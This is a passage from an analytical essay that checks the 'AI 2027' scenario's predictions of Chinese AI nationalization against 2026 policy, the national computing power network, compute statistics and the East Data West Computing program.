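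These steps involve the state more closely in the laboratories, which is some evidence for AI 2027's first claim, nationalization in the loose sense of state direction. But they were meant to stop technology from leaving the country. Nobody in the Reuters account proposed that the three companies share models or chips with each other.

### Xi's speech and the months after it

On July 17, 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He praised open source, in which companies publish their models for anyone to use, and said that China had advanced AI Plus and built an ecosystem in which all kinds of organizations could thrive. He did not mention AGI, but he called for AI to stay under human control at all times and for measures to "forestall loss of control".

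Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls that last phrase Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubts that he means by it what Western safety researchers do. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks safety moved up the agenda because Chinese models had come close to the frontier. Officials had raised similar concerns earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning in January 2025 against "reckless competition" among countries. MIRI wants an international agreement on AI and chose quotations that suggest a willingness to cooperate.

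A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of secret intentions. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published the next day, includes the view of one staff member, Jordan, that it could be an exercise in handling foreigners, like Xi's 2017 defense of free trade at Davos. Four of the newsletter's staff estimated what Beijing would do when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos:

| | Company releases it freely | Ministries and trusted firms get it first | State keeps the best version for itself |
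|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The forecasts in the last column average 22.5%. Jordan and Lily both give that outcome low odds, partly because private firms have done so well. Jordan thinks the crackdown on technology companies earlier in the decade taught Xi not to rely on the state for breakthroughs. Irene Zhang points to China's history of secret strategic projects and thinks hiding a model would be easier than hiding a mine or a factory. But China has few star researchers, and many have lived abroad, so Irene expects the state to absorb part of an existing laboratory instead of founding a secret one.

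ChinaTalk's story for that outcome resembles part of AI 2027. Zhipu becomes the national champion, and the government persuades other companies to sign over much of their compute to it, including some in Southeast Asia. The chips stay where they are, so even the forecast most favorable to a state takeover doesn't include a central compute site like the one AI 2027 places at Tianwan.

Beijing's next step was milder than the July talks had suggested. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, and that the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Nine days later, Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for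 overseas use* (2026) cited an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that AI companies could continue their commercial efforts as usual. A government preparing to merge these companies into a closed project would have little reason to protect their foreign sales.

Beijing's tone on AI has changed more than its policy. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view, but the article does not call for slowing down. It does show that the idea of an intelligence explosion now circulates near the top of the Party. In AI 2027, that idea makes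 the General Secretary rush to catch up. *Qiushi* presented it as a danger, and a leader who took the danger seriously might put the laboratories under guard or might just want them to be more careful.

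## The case for central coordination without one site

China already has a program for pooling compute without moving the computers, called the national computing power network. If the program reflects Beijing's intentions, China would take a middle course between a national AGI project and open competition. The central government would decide where new data centers go, keep a live record of what they contain and give everyone a common way to rent them. Companies, telecom carriers and local governments would still own the machines. In April 2026 the leadership made the network one of six national infrastructure networks, along with water, power, telecoms, urban pipes and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

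The main motive for central coordination is to reduce waste. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Schaefer argues that the Chinese state can do little more to speed up chip research but can directly reduce waste in data centers. Much of that waste comes from organizations that run their own servers. By one official think tank's measure, about 28% of Chinese computing demand has moved to the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Many organizations with small installations therefore compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a big cloud company would.

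### How the network works

People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that the computing network sends a user's data and task to a machine with spare capacity and then returns the result, whereas a power grid brings electricity to the user. Doing this nationally requires a register of the machines, a way to see how busy they are, fast connections between them and a marketplace that matches jobs to machines.

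Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, runs a test version of the register that shows the capacity, workload and utilization of data centers in real time. In June 2026 it covered about 72% of China's "intelligent computing" capacity, the official term for computing built for AI. Cheng's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, gave a similar figure in July. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that MIIT announced in September that monitoring covered the whole country. MIIT was probably referring to its own platform. The science ministry oversees another network, which links supercomputers and gives researchers and small companies access to more than 200,000 AI chips, China Daily reports. So even coordination is shared among several ministries.

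By June, China had more than 70 data lines between the computing hubs and the main centers of demand, and the government had approved 17 regional exchange points. Network delay is often no longer a problem. Data crosses the 300 km between Beijing and Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, in 4.2 milliseconds, according to *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026), a report for the business magazine Caixin. Moving large volumes of data is harder. One computing executive told Caixin that sending a full training dataset from east to west over the network might take months, and that companies sometimes ship hard drives instead.

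The scheduling software places jobs based on how urgent they are, how much the customer will pay and which type of chip they need. The showcase jobs are small. For example, a radiologist at a hospital in Jingzhou, Hubei province, uploads CT scans and gets a preliminary reading in under ten seconds. By September the national marketplace had more than 10,000 business users, 200 suppliers and 2,000 products, and its operators were connecting it to platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China.

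Much of this is still only a catalogue of computing resources. Gao described registration as the first of three stages. He expects the network to begin coordinating tasks among selected participants over the next five years, either within one company or between cooperating firms. A public service in which users neither know nor care where their jobs run could take one or two decades.

Nobody has settled who will be in charge of the network, either. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that only practice would show whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how its members should share the benefits. A national AGI project would almost certainly have to decide who is in charge.

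### What the EFLOPS figures measure

Officials measure the network's growth in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of calculations per second. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity in June 2026. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI training. If the official figure also uses 16-bit arithmetic, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s, somewhat less than the 3 million that AI 2027 projects for China in mid-2026.

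*Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), from the research firm Trivium China, compares Inner Mongolia's 277 EFLOPS to the size of Colossus 1, xAI's campus in Memphis. By that rough comparison, China's whole official capacity is about eight such campuses.

Comparisons over time need more care:

| Date | Intelligent computing capacity (EFLOPS) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT's count at the time |
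| June 2025 | 789 | implied by 177% growth in the following year |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | official count |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | official count |
| End of 2030 | 9,800 | MIIT's target |

The 2024 figure that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites can't belong to the same series as the others, because China did not install almost eight times its existing stock of AI chips in six months. The most likely explanation is a change of number format. AI chips are many times faster at 16-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit, so the same machines can give very different totals.

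Even a consistent total would not show how large a model China could train. It adds up the rated top speeds of chips and counts idle chips as much as busy ones, although chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. For training a single large model, two data centers of 100 EFLOPS are less useful than one of 200. The total also combines Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, which use different software. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* (2025) concludes that the two kinds can't form one seamless cloud and that the platform may have to let customers choose their hardware. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Gao Linli of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads says developers can't afford to adapt to each vendor's tools.

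MIIT's 2030 target is better evidence of the government's intentions than the current total. Reaching the target of 9,800 EFLOPS would require growth of about 40% a year from mid-2026, whereas in AI 2027, China's compute nearly triples in a little over a year. The target may be deliberately easy. Jeremy Wallace says in DigiChina's forum that China tends to exceed its clean-energy plans, and the same may be true of its computing plans. Still, a government that expected 2027 to be the decisive year would probably aim for much faster growth.

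### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The fullest account of the network's funding is Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (June 9, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on connected data centers across the country. The plan was still in early discussions, and its details could change.

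Most of the money would come from state investment funds and government debt, including special bonds that usually run for more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. State carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centers, and at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. The planners hoped to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028. Including the power grid could raise the cost to at least 5 trillion yuan.

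Trivium China argues in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that the sum is not new. In January 2025, officials presenting data infrastructure guidelines had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the officials' projection was for total investment, while Bloomberg's sources left out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Either figure comes to about $60 billion a year. The biggest American cloud companies were on course for $760 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, though data centers cost less to build in China.

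MIIT's five-year blueprint, released in September, gives a larger sum of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) by the end of 2030. That sum covers information infrastructure in general, so it isn't evidence that the data center plan has grown.

The choice of operators matters more to AI 2027's prediction than the amount. China Mobile and China Telecom do not lead in frontier models. Under the plan, they would hold a large stock of new chips and rent them out, and a laboratory would presumably have to compete for them with hospitals, factories and city governments. Bloomberg found it unclear how the network would work alongside private companies' own data centers, where most of China's best models come from. Planners would need to settle that first if AI 2027's scenario were right.

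On June 18, nine days after Bloomberg's report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in building the network, with the commission coordinating and giving guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). This is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, and it is an odd description of state carriers spending the proceeds of government bonds. Still, it would be a surprising statement from a planning agency if the state were beginning to take over AI research, as it does in AI 2027 during those same weeks.

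### Computing beside wind and solar farms

Officials call the network's layout "8+10+3", for its eight national hubs, the ten data center clusters within them and three "computing-electricity coordination zones". The coordination zones seem most similar to the zone at Tianwan, because they also put computing near its power supply. But their power is mostly wind and solar, and their computers serve many customers.

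Coordination can mean building data centers where there is power to spare. The showpiece is Zhongwei, in the northwestern region of Ningxia. On May 2, 2026, the state-owned Datang group opened a 500 MW solar farm there, with four dedicated lines to a nearby computing park and wind power for when the sun isn't shining. People's Daily expects the farm to generate 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 110 MW. The zone in AI 2027 draws 2 GW in early 2027, which is the average output of about 18 such farms.

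Coordination can also mean moving computing work to another place or time. In December 2025, Shanghai's grid company and China Telecom simulated a local peak in electricity demand. Within three minutes they moved jobs running on 104 AI processors to a data center in Fujian province, which cut the load in Shanghai by 50 kilowatts. Guangdong has tried having three large data centers do more of their non-urgent computing when electricity is cheap.

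These are early experiments. One energy researcher told Zhao and colleagues that the experimental phase would probably last another three years. They also report that shares in Datang's listed power company more than doubled in a month, although the company warned investors that it had no part in running the computing center and no project of this kind in operation.

Xinhua doesn't name the three coordination zones, but its examples of the policy are Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, both far from the Jiangsu coast. Trivium China estimated in May that Inner Mongolia had about 17% of China's AI compute. The region plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing infrastructure, but projects already operating make up only 7.5% of that. Xinhua reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies have a presence there.

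Central coordination can still concentrate computing in a few places. By March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80% of national capacity. Qingyang, in Gansu province, had no large data halls when it became a hub in 2021, and it expects to pass 200 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale parks, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in DigiChina's forum that the Five-Year Plan explores "ultra-large" AI clusters. Some of these sites could eventually be as big as the early zone in AI 2027. Inner Mongolia currently looks more likely than Jiangsu to become the center of Chinese AI computing, if any one region does.

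### Renting spare chips and commandeering them

In AI 2027, the state gives one developer first claim on most of the country's new chips. Participants in the network have to do much less. Owners list their idle machines, and customers rent them. The Five-Year Plan encourages this with government purchases of computing services and support for leasing, and officials are testing "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small firms.

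Training a frontier model requires many thousands of matching chips, close together, for weeks or months, during which nobody else can use them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of China's 2.2 million H100-equivalents are idle and spread evenly over 300 data centers. That would be 660,000 in total, more than twice the size of Colossus 1, but only 2,200 at each center. A good marketplace could find work for those chips, such as processing hospital scans or running customer-service chatbots, but it could not turn them into one machine. Training a single model across distant sites is difficult even with a few large campuses.

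Only the training run needs a huge cluster. A national scheduling system could assign much of a laboratory's other work, such as generating training data or running experiments, to scattered chips. Gao's second stage, in which selected firms share out tasks, is about the closest thing to the scenario's collective in the official plans for the network. But he allowed five years for it and was describing firms that cooperate, presumably by choice.

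The best argument that the network is a step toward AI 2027 is that it would make a later takeover easier. To requisition chips, a government has to know where they are, how busy they are and how to reach them, and the network is collecting this information. If the 2 trillion yuan plan goes ahead, state carriers, whose managers the government appoints, will also operate many of the new data centers. An emergency order would therefore be more practical in 2028 than in 2024. The mixture of chips and the distances between them would still be obstacles, and the network gives leaders no additional reason to issue such an order.

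### The scenario's mid-2026 steps and what happened

AI 2027 predicted that China would begin nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026. In May 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang visited data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and called for easy-to-use Chinese hardware and software, according to Trivium China. He was there to inspect progress on the national network. Over the following months, officials discussed keeping the best models in China and drafted export controls on AI. These steps brought the state closer to the companies as a regulator, but did not nationalize their research.

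Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argued in DigiChina's forum in March that the state was shaping firms' incentives without telling them which models to build. One example is a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Sun's description fits most of what had happened by December. There is no public sign that the government has begun nationalizing the companies, even in the loose sense of directing their research.

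AI 2027 predicted that the merger would start with shared ideas and reach shared model weights by the end of the year, but there is no public sign of that either. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, notes in the same forum that the Five-Year Plan even promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners on state-funded projects.

The state has intervened in the chip supply, mostly over where chips come from. It required companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200, and in May a security agency cleared nine types of Chinese AI chip for wider use, Bloomberg reports. The draft plan's 80% rule would go further in the same direction. A government could adapt these powers to favor one laboratory. In AI 2027, though, over 80% of new chips already go to a single site, and the official figures show nothing that concentrated. China added about 1,400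 EFLOPS in the year to June 2026. Qingyang, which People's Daily presents as a model of concentrated building, expected to add about 90 EFLOPS during 2026, roughly 6% of that amount.

The official program also stuck with its many sites. In October, Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) described 36 data centers that serve Huawei, JD.com and other companies from Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing. It also praised a computing center in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei with cool air and cheap hydropower. Neither this article nor Xinhua's September report on the network mentions Tianwan.

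The date in AI 2027 therefore looks wrong for all four claims, though state direction of chips comes nearest to a partial success. How much this counts against the prediction depends on the reason for the delay. If Beijing's decision slips in proportion to AI progress, it would come in spring 2027, so December 2026 is too early to rule it out. But delay also makes that decision harder, because as carriers, ministries and provinces put more money into a dispersed network, more of them will have something to lose if nearly all new chips go to one place.

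### What secrecy could hide

Official accounts might look much the same even if a secret project were in its first months. Beijing could hide a powerful model for a time, as in ChinaTalk's "black-box" scenario, where outsiders hear only rumors. It could also hide an instruction to a few companies to brief one another, or a decision to reserve land and power for a site. In AI 2027, the companies at first share only ideas, and the zone has electricity well before it has the chips to use it. The steps due in 2026 are the easiest to conceal, so silence about them is only moderate evidence that they haven't happened.

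Large numbers of chips are harder to hide. In June, Peng Cheng Laboratory's monitoring system did not cover 28% of the official total computing capacity, or about 500 EFLOPS. Most of that capacity presumably belongs to ordinary companies and small data centers. Even if all of it served a secret project, the project would have only about half a million H100-equivalents, a quarter of what the zone has in early 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario.

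A military cluster might not appear in the official total. But Alibaba and ByteDance can't buy the chips that go into it, and if it took 80% of new chips, cloud customers would soon notice the shortage.

In the scenario, Tianwan has 2 GW of computing by February 2027, about twice the power of the largest AI data center operating anywhere in November 2026. Zhao and colleagues say a large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build. If Beijing were on the scenario's schedule, the buildings would be under construction by December 2026, and commercial satellites could photograph them.

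## Can Beijing make the provinces follow one plan?

Filling the zone at Tianwan would mean telling every other province to expect almost none of the country's new AI chips. Beijing has never given such an order. Since 2022, though, it has used a program called East Data West Computing to try to influence where the country builds data centers. The program's results are the best available evidence of how provinces behave when a national plan conflicts with their own ambitions.

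### The 2022 design

The program was meant to move data processing from the crowded east to the interior, where land and power are plentiful. In 2022 the east had 80% of China's compute, while the west had 70% of its renewable energy, according to Irene and Nick's ChinaTalk article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. When the NDRC approved the four most remote sites, TechCentral reported that data centers in the east were struggling to expand because local governments limited their electricity use. Beijing also hoped to spread the benefits of the digital economy beyond the coast. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats*, an early critique, argued that the program defied market logic because technology companies want to process data close to their customers.

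The NDRC launched the program in February 2022, two years after the idea first appeared in its documents. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defense institute, places it in a series of national projects that carried water, electricity and gas across the country. Planners named eight regions, called hubs, where they wanted to concentrate computing, and ten smaller areas within them, called clusters, for the big data centers.

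| Hub | Clusters | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Around the capital |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Around Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau | Shaoguan | Inland from Guangzhou and Shenzhen |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Around western China's two biggest cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Remote |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote |
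| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Remote |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Remote |

Irene and Nick point out that only the last four hubs can reasonably count as remote. Some of the clusters are close to big coastal markets. At Wuhu, Huawei and the three state telecom carriers are turning former rice fields on a 760-acre river island into a "data island". TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* reports that planners chose the site because it is close to Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing.

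The plan never required the coast to stop building. Jobs that can't tolerate delay, such as guiding driverless cars, were to stay in the east, while storage and model training could move west. Provincial officials lead the groups that carry out the plan in several hubs, including the Yangtze River Delta, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Almost every major region got a share, so the plan is only a mild test of whether provinces obey Beijing, and a single zone would require far more of them.

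### Where the capacity went

In 2025 a research institute under MIIT published figures on where China's data centers are. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, ranked first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The rest of the top ten were Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Gansu and Ningxia, two of the four remote hubs, were not in the top ten. Irene and Nick conclude that most new computing has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities.

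More recent figures fit the official plan better. The energy research firm BloombergNEF found in September 2026 that more than half of the data center projects in China's pipeline were in the north and northwest, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). BloombergNEF expects that region to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028 and says it could have a third of the total by 2030. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363 EFLOPS in August 2026.

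These accounts are compatible, because the ranking describes what China had already built and the pipeline describes what it is building now. It is harder to tell how much of the shift Beijing caused. The city of Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia's showpiece, began seeking data centers in 2013, nine years before the national program. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Huawei came to discuss a site that year and that Apple signed an agreement in 2018. In The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*, Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centers, gives commercial reasons for choosing Ulanqab. Training large models uses a lot of electricity and tolerates slight network delays, and the city is cold, has cheap power and is close enough to Beijing. Wang says the industry is also building in the east for work that needs quick responses.

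Companies moved west once AI training gave them a reason to. The national plan helped by providing data lines, power and official backing, but it did not force them to move. Computing is still far less concentrated than in AI 2027. Ulanqab has 190 EFLOPS, more than 90% of it for AI, which is about 8% of the national AI total in June 2026. In the scenario, the zone ends up with well over half of China's compute.

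### Empty racks and idle chips

Before the program began, remote provinces were building data centers that had few customers. The Star's *Empty data centres mushroom in China's far-flung provinces* (2020) warned that many could become "high-tech ghost towns", and MERICS notes that the centers in Zhongwei were two-thirds idle in 2021.

The national program did not fix this. Irene and Nick cite a report in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* on an AI computing center more than 20 km outside a western city. Its builders chose the site for its cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Less than half of the center's server racks held any equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30% of capacity, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. The center cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. According to the same report, China had nearly 150 AI computing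 centers in operation by late 2024 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

An industry association in Beijing found similar results in three of the four remote clusters. Hanso reports that only 34–41% of rack space was in use in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, while a national plan from 2021 had set a target of 60%. Many western centers stored files instead of computing anything, and analysts started calling the program "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

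Distance was part of the problem. A private line carrying one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some jobs the line made up 75% of the cost. Data from Qingyang traveled west to Lanzhou and back through Xi'an before reaching the east. Some western centers also had ordinary processors when customers wanted AI chips. Skilled staff were scarce too. In 2021, 87.5% of China's data center workers were in the north, east and south of the country.

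Demand has grown since then. China Daily reports that Qingyang's AI capacity passed 100 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, meeting its target and about doubling in a year. In Ulanqab, the most successful western city, 460,000 of the 720,000 racks that companies have built are in operation, or 64%. That is much better than the earlier 34–41%, but 260,000 racks are still out of use.

A government that wanted more compute for AGI would care mainly about idle chips rather than empty racks. A server running at 30% utilization wastes chips, which China can't easily replace, whereas an empty rack wastes space in a building.

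### Why every city wants its own

Chinese officials get promoted for visible achievements in fields that Beijing has declared important, and they have to produce them before they move to their next post. American Affairs describes this incentive as the way the system turns national priorities into local action. Data centers suit ambitious mayors because they are quick to build and easy to show off, and a mayor may have moved to another job before anyone can tell whether the data center has customers.

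National funding adds to the pressure on provinces. The central government's AI investment fund has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces must put up matching money to have a chance at it. Those that do then need results to justify what they have spent.

Cities also compete for customers. Since late 2023 the NDRC has encouraged computing vouchers, with which a local government usually pays 30–60% of a company's bill for renting compute. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million, and Shanghai covers 80% of some training fees. Each city hopes to draw AI companies to its own data centers. A start-up in Hangzhou with a 60% discount has little reason to look for slightly cheaper computing in Gansu, so a policy that Beijing promoted works against a national division of labor.

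Places that Beijing left out of its 2022 plan joined in as well. According to Zhang and Xu (2026), Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, which has no national hub, offers compute subsidies, electricity rebates and a fund of 2 billion yuan, over half of which it has already invested. Hanso found projects billed as connected to the plan in Xinjiang and Tibet, which the plan also omitted. Local targets can be very ambitious. Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, and its government documents call for 800 in Zhongwei by 2027, more than a third of what the whole country had in June 2026. Hanso thinks this target is unfeasible.

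An American Affairs article is more favorable, describing the program as real central planning that pushed poor inland provinces to specialize. Guizhou, which has cheap hydropower and no significant AI laboratories, has become a large data center host. But the same article says provinces like Guizhou found their roles because of their natural advantages, without instructions from Beijing. If so, Guizhou is a poor example of a province following orders.

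### The electricity mistake

The NDRC justified the move west partly by saying that electricity can account for 70% of a data center's operating costs. Jiemian's *When power meets computing* cites more recent brokerage estimates that put the share at over half. These figures may be accurate, but operating costs exclude the building and the chips. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW AI facility over three years.

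If electricity is 70% of operating costs and 5% of all costs, operating costs are about 7% of the total. As a rough check, a 400 MW facility running constantly at Ulanqab's price of 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $550 million on electricity in three years. If that is 5% of the total, the total is about $11 billion, mostly for chips and construction. A company that built in the east and paid twice as much for power would add about 5% to its costs, about as much as it would lose if its chips sat idle for two months of the three years.

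Cheap power was therefore a weak reason to put expensive chips where few customers wanted to use them. The argument was stronger for the data centers planners had in mind in 2022, many of which stored files and ran websites on much cheaper equipment. Electricity now also matters because a company may not be able to get enough of it. In some parts of China, connecting a data center to the grid takes longer than building it, while western regions have power to spare.

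Chip costs also make the local rivalry more harmful. Dividing advanced chips into fifty small stocks, each used 30% of the time, holds back the whole country's AI research, which is worse than a bad investment in half-empty buildings.

### Beijing's attempts to slow local building

By mid-2025 the waste was obvious to the central government. Tom's Hardware reported that the NDRC had begun a review of the whole sector, examined new projects more strictly and banned small computing projects that local governments paid for themselves. Investors and officials had scrapped more than 100 data center projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Many of those cancellations came before the new rules, so weak demand was probably a major cause.

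In July 2025 Xi publicly complained that local officials were all chasing the same industries, naming AI, computing power and electric cars. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) reports that he also criticized officials who start ambitious projects to win promotion, then avoid responsibility when the projects fail.

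That autumn Beijing reportedly ordered new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed, according to investingLive (2025), relaying a news report. Since most Chinese data centers have received some state money, the rule reaches far beyond government projects. The order, which reportedly cost some builders money, is a better sign of central power than the hubs are, because Beijing was taking something away. But it covered only the choice of chips and did not require any data center to move.

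The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, reads this as Beijing reasserting its authority over where capacity goes. Large projects now need national approval before construction. In July, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumored guidance from the NDRC and MIIT that would limit the types of data center local governments may build. Later that month, energy planners for the first time required developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

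Local governments kept announcing projects anyway. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, found a nationwide scramble in July, with towns and counties winning investment from major cities. A town in Dongguan planned to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island. Dongguan belongs to the Guangdong hub, but the hub's official cluster is at Shaoguan, in the north of the province. Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan center. Some of the Dongguan money may never arrive, but officials there evidently did not think Xi's complaint applied to them.

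Some governments get around the rules by making deals with each other. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's 2026 plan for an energy and computing hub (*重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*) sets a target of 100 EFLOPS by 2027, up from about 3 in 2024. Under the plan, companies would build a large Chongqing computing base in Xinjiang. This is broadly what Beijing wants, since it puts machines near western power, but Chongqing can still claim a hub of its own.

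Beijing also has difficulty controlling the money. A national audit published in June 2026 found that 15 counties had evaded debt limits by borrowing through state-owned companies, and that 17 had exaggerated the expected returns of 69 projects to obtain 12 billion yuan in bonds. SinoInsider's *PRC's 2025 audit report exposes various risks in the CCP regime*, a commentary hostile to the Party, summarizes the findings. The audit shows how local officials get around central spending rules, but it covered local projects in general and doesn't show that these counties were building data centers.

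Zhongwei now rewards data center builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment, Hanso reports, so they get nothing for an empty building. Changing what officials and builders get paid for may work better than telling them to stop.

### Could the provinces block a single zone?

Bartley argues that local governments keep their freedom in ordinary industries, but that the Party takes direct control of technologies it considers strategically vital, which since 2022 have increasingly included computing. Bartley therefore thinks that "fragmented authoritarianism", political scientists' term for a system in which ministries and local governments bargain over policy, is out of date as a description of how China governs AI. If Bartley is right, the provinces may not be able to stop Beijing from putting most of the country's chips in one place.

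Under East Data West Computing, the provinces' most common fault was building too eagerly. Beijing asked for data centers and got hundreds more than were needed. This record doesn't show that provinces can veto a national plan. Officials this eager to build may resist an order to go without data centers, but Beijing never gave them such an order under the program.

The provinces would also have less power over the zone than over an ordinary building program. They control land, local permits and subsidies, but not the supply of new chips, most of which come from a few manufacturers or through imports that the central government already has to approve. To carry out the scenario's plan, Beijing would need Jiangsu to build a site and suppliers to deliver chips to it. The other provinces could complain, hide some of their chips or buy more through local state-owned companies, but they couldn't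 stop the deliveries. They would matter much more if Beijing tried to seize machines already running, which the scenario mostly avoids.

Waste could instead give Beijing a reason to impose a single site. China is short of chips, local governments have scattered many of them among underused centers, and Xi is annoyed about it. If persuasion and approval rules keep failing, leaders might decide that the only way to stop this is to send new chips to one place.

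This is a good argument for central control over who gets chips, but a much weaker argument for a single site. Beijing could ration new chips among the ten clusters, or refuse them to any center with low utilization. Its main response so far, the national computing power network, is meant to put idle machines to work where they are. A single zone would also waste more building space, since the empty racks in Ulanqab and Qingyang would stay unused.

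Timing is a more serious obstacle than a provincial veto. Even with a boom in AI training, East Data West Computing took more than four years to bring half of the project pipeline to a whole region of the country. In AI 2027, Beijing brings 60% of all compute to one site in a little over a year. Chips are easier to redirect than construction projects, so the zone could fill faster than the program did, but the program has never come close to the scenario's pace.

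### What Jiangsu would gain and others would lose

Jiangsu's leaders would probably want the zone, even though their province already ranks third for data centers and is important in computing without it. Hosting the country's most important project would get them noticed by the people who decide promotions, and Beijing would presumably pay for most of it.

The benefits to ordinary residents would be smaller. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) found that local people in Guizhou see better jobs and infrastructure, but researchers consider the economic benefits limited, and the province has heavy debts. Much of the work is temporary. The nearly 30,000 construction workers in Ulanqab's high-tech zone will leave when the buildings are finished. The zone also hopes to attract related businesses, such as makers of server cabinets and companies that label data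 for AI training. A secret site would offer fewer opportunities for such businesses, and Jiangsu's companies couldn't rent its computers.

The zone's electricity use would be the main burden. At 4 GW, it would use about 35 billion kilowatt-hours a year, almost four times what Ulanqab's whole computing industry will use in 2026. BloombergNEF already expects high prices and energy quotas to hold back data centers in the Yangtze River Delta. Under the energy plan that SinoInsider summarizes, eastern regions must meet 70% of their new energy demand from local sources by 2030. Tianwan is a local source, but Jiangsu would have to replace whatever power the zone took from its homes and factories. Nuclear power isn't renewable, so the zone would also fit poorly with the new rule that pairs data centers with renewable projects. Beijing wrote these rules and could grant exemptions from all of them.

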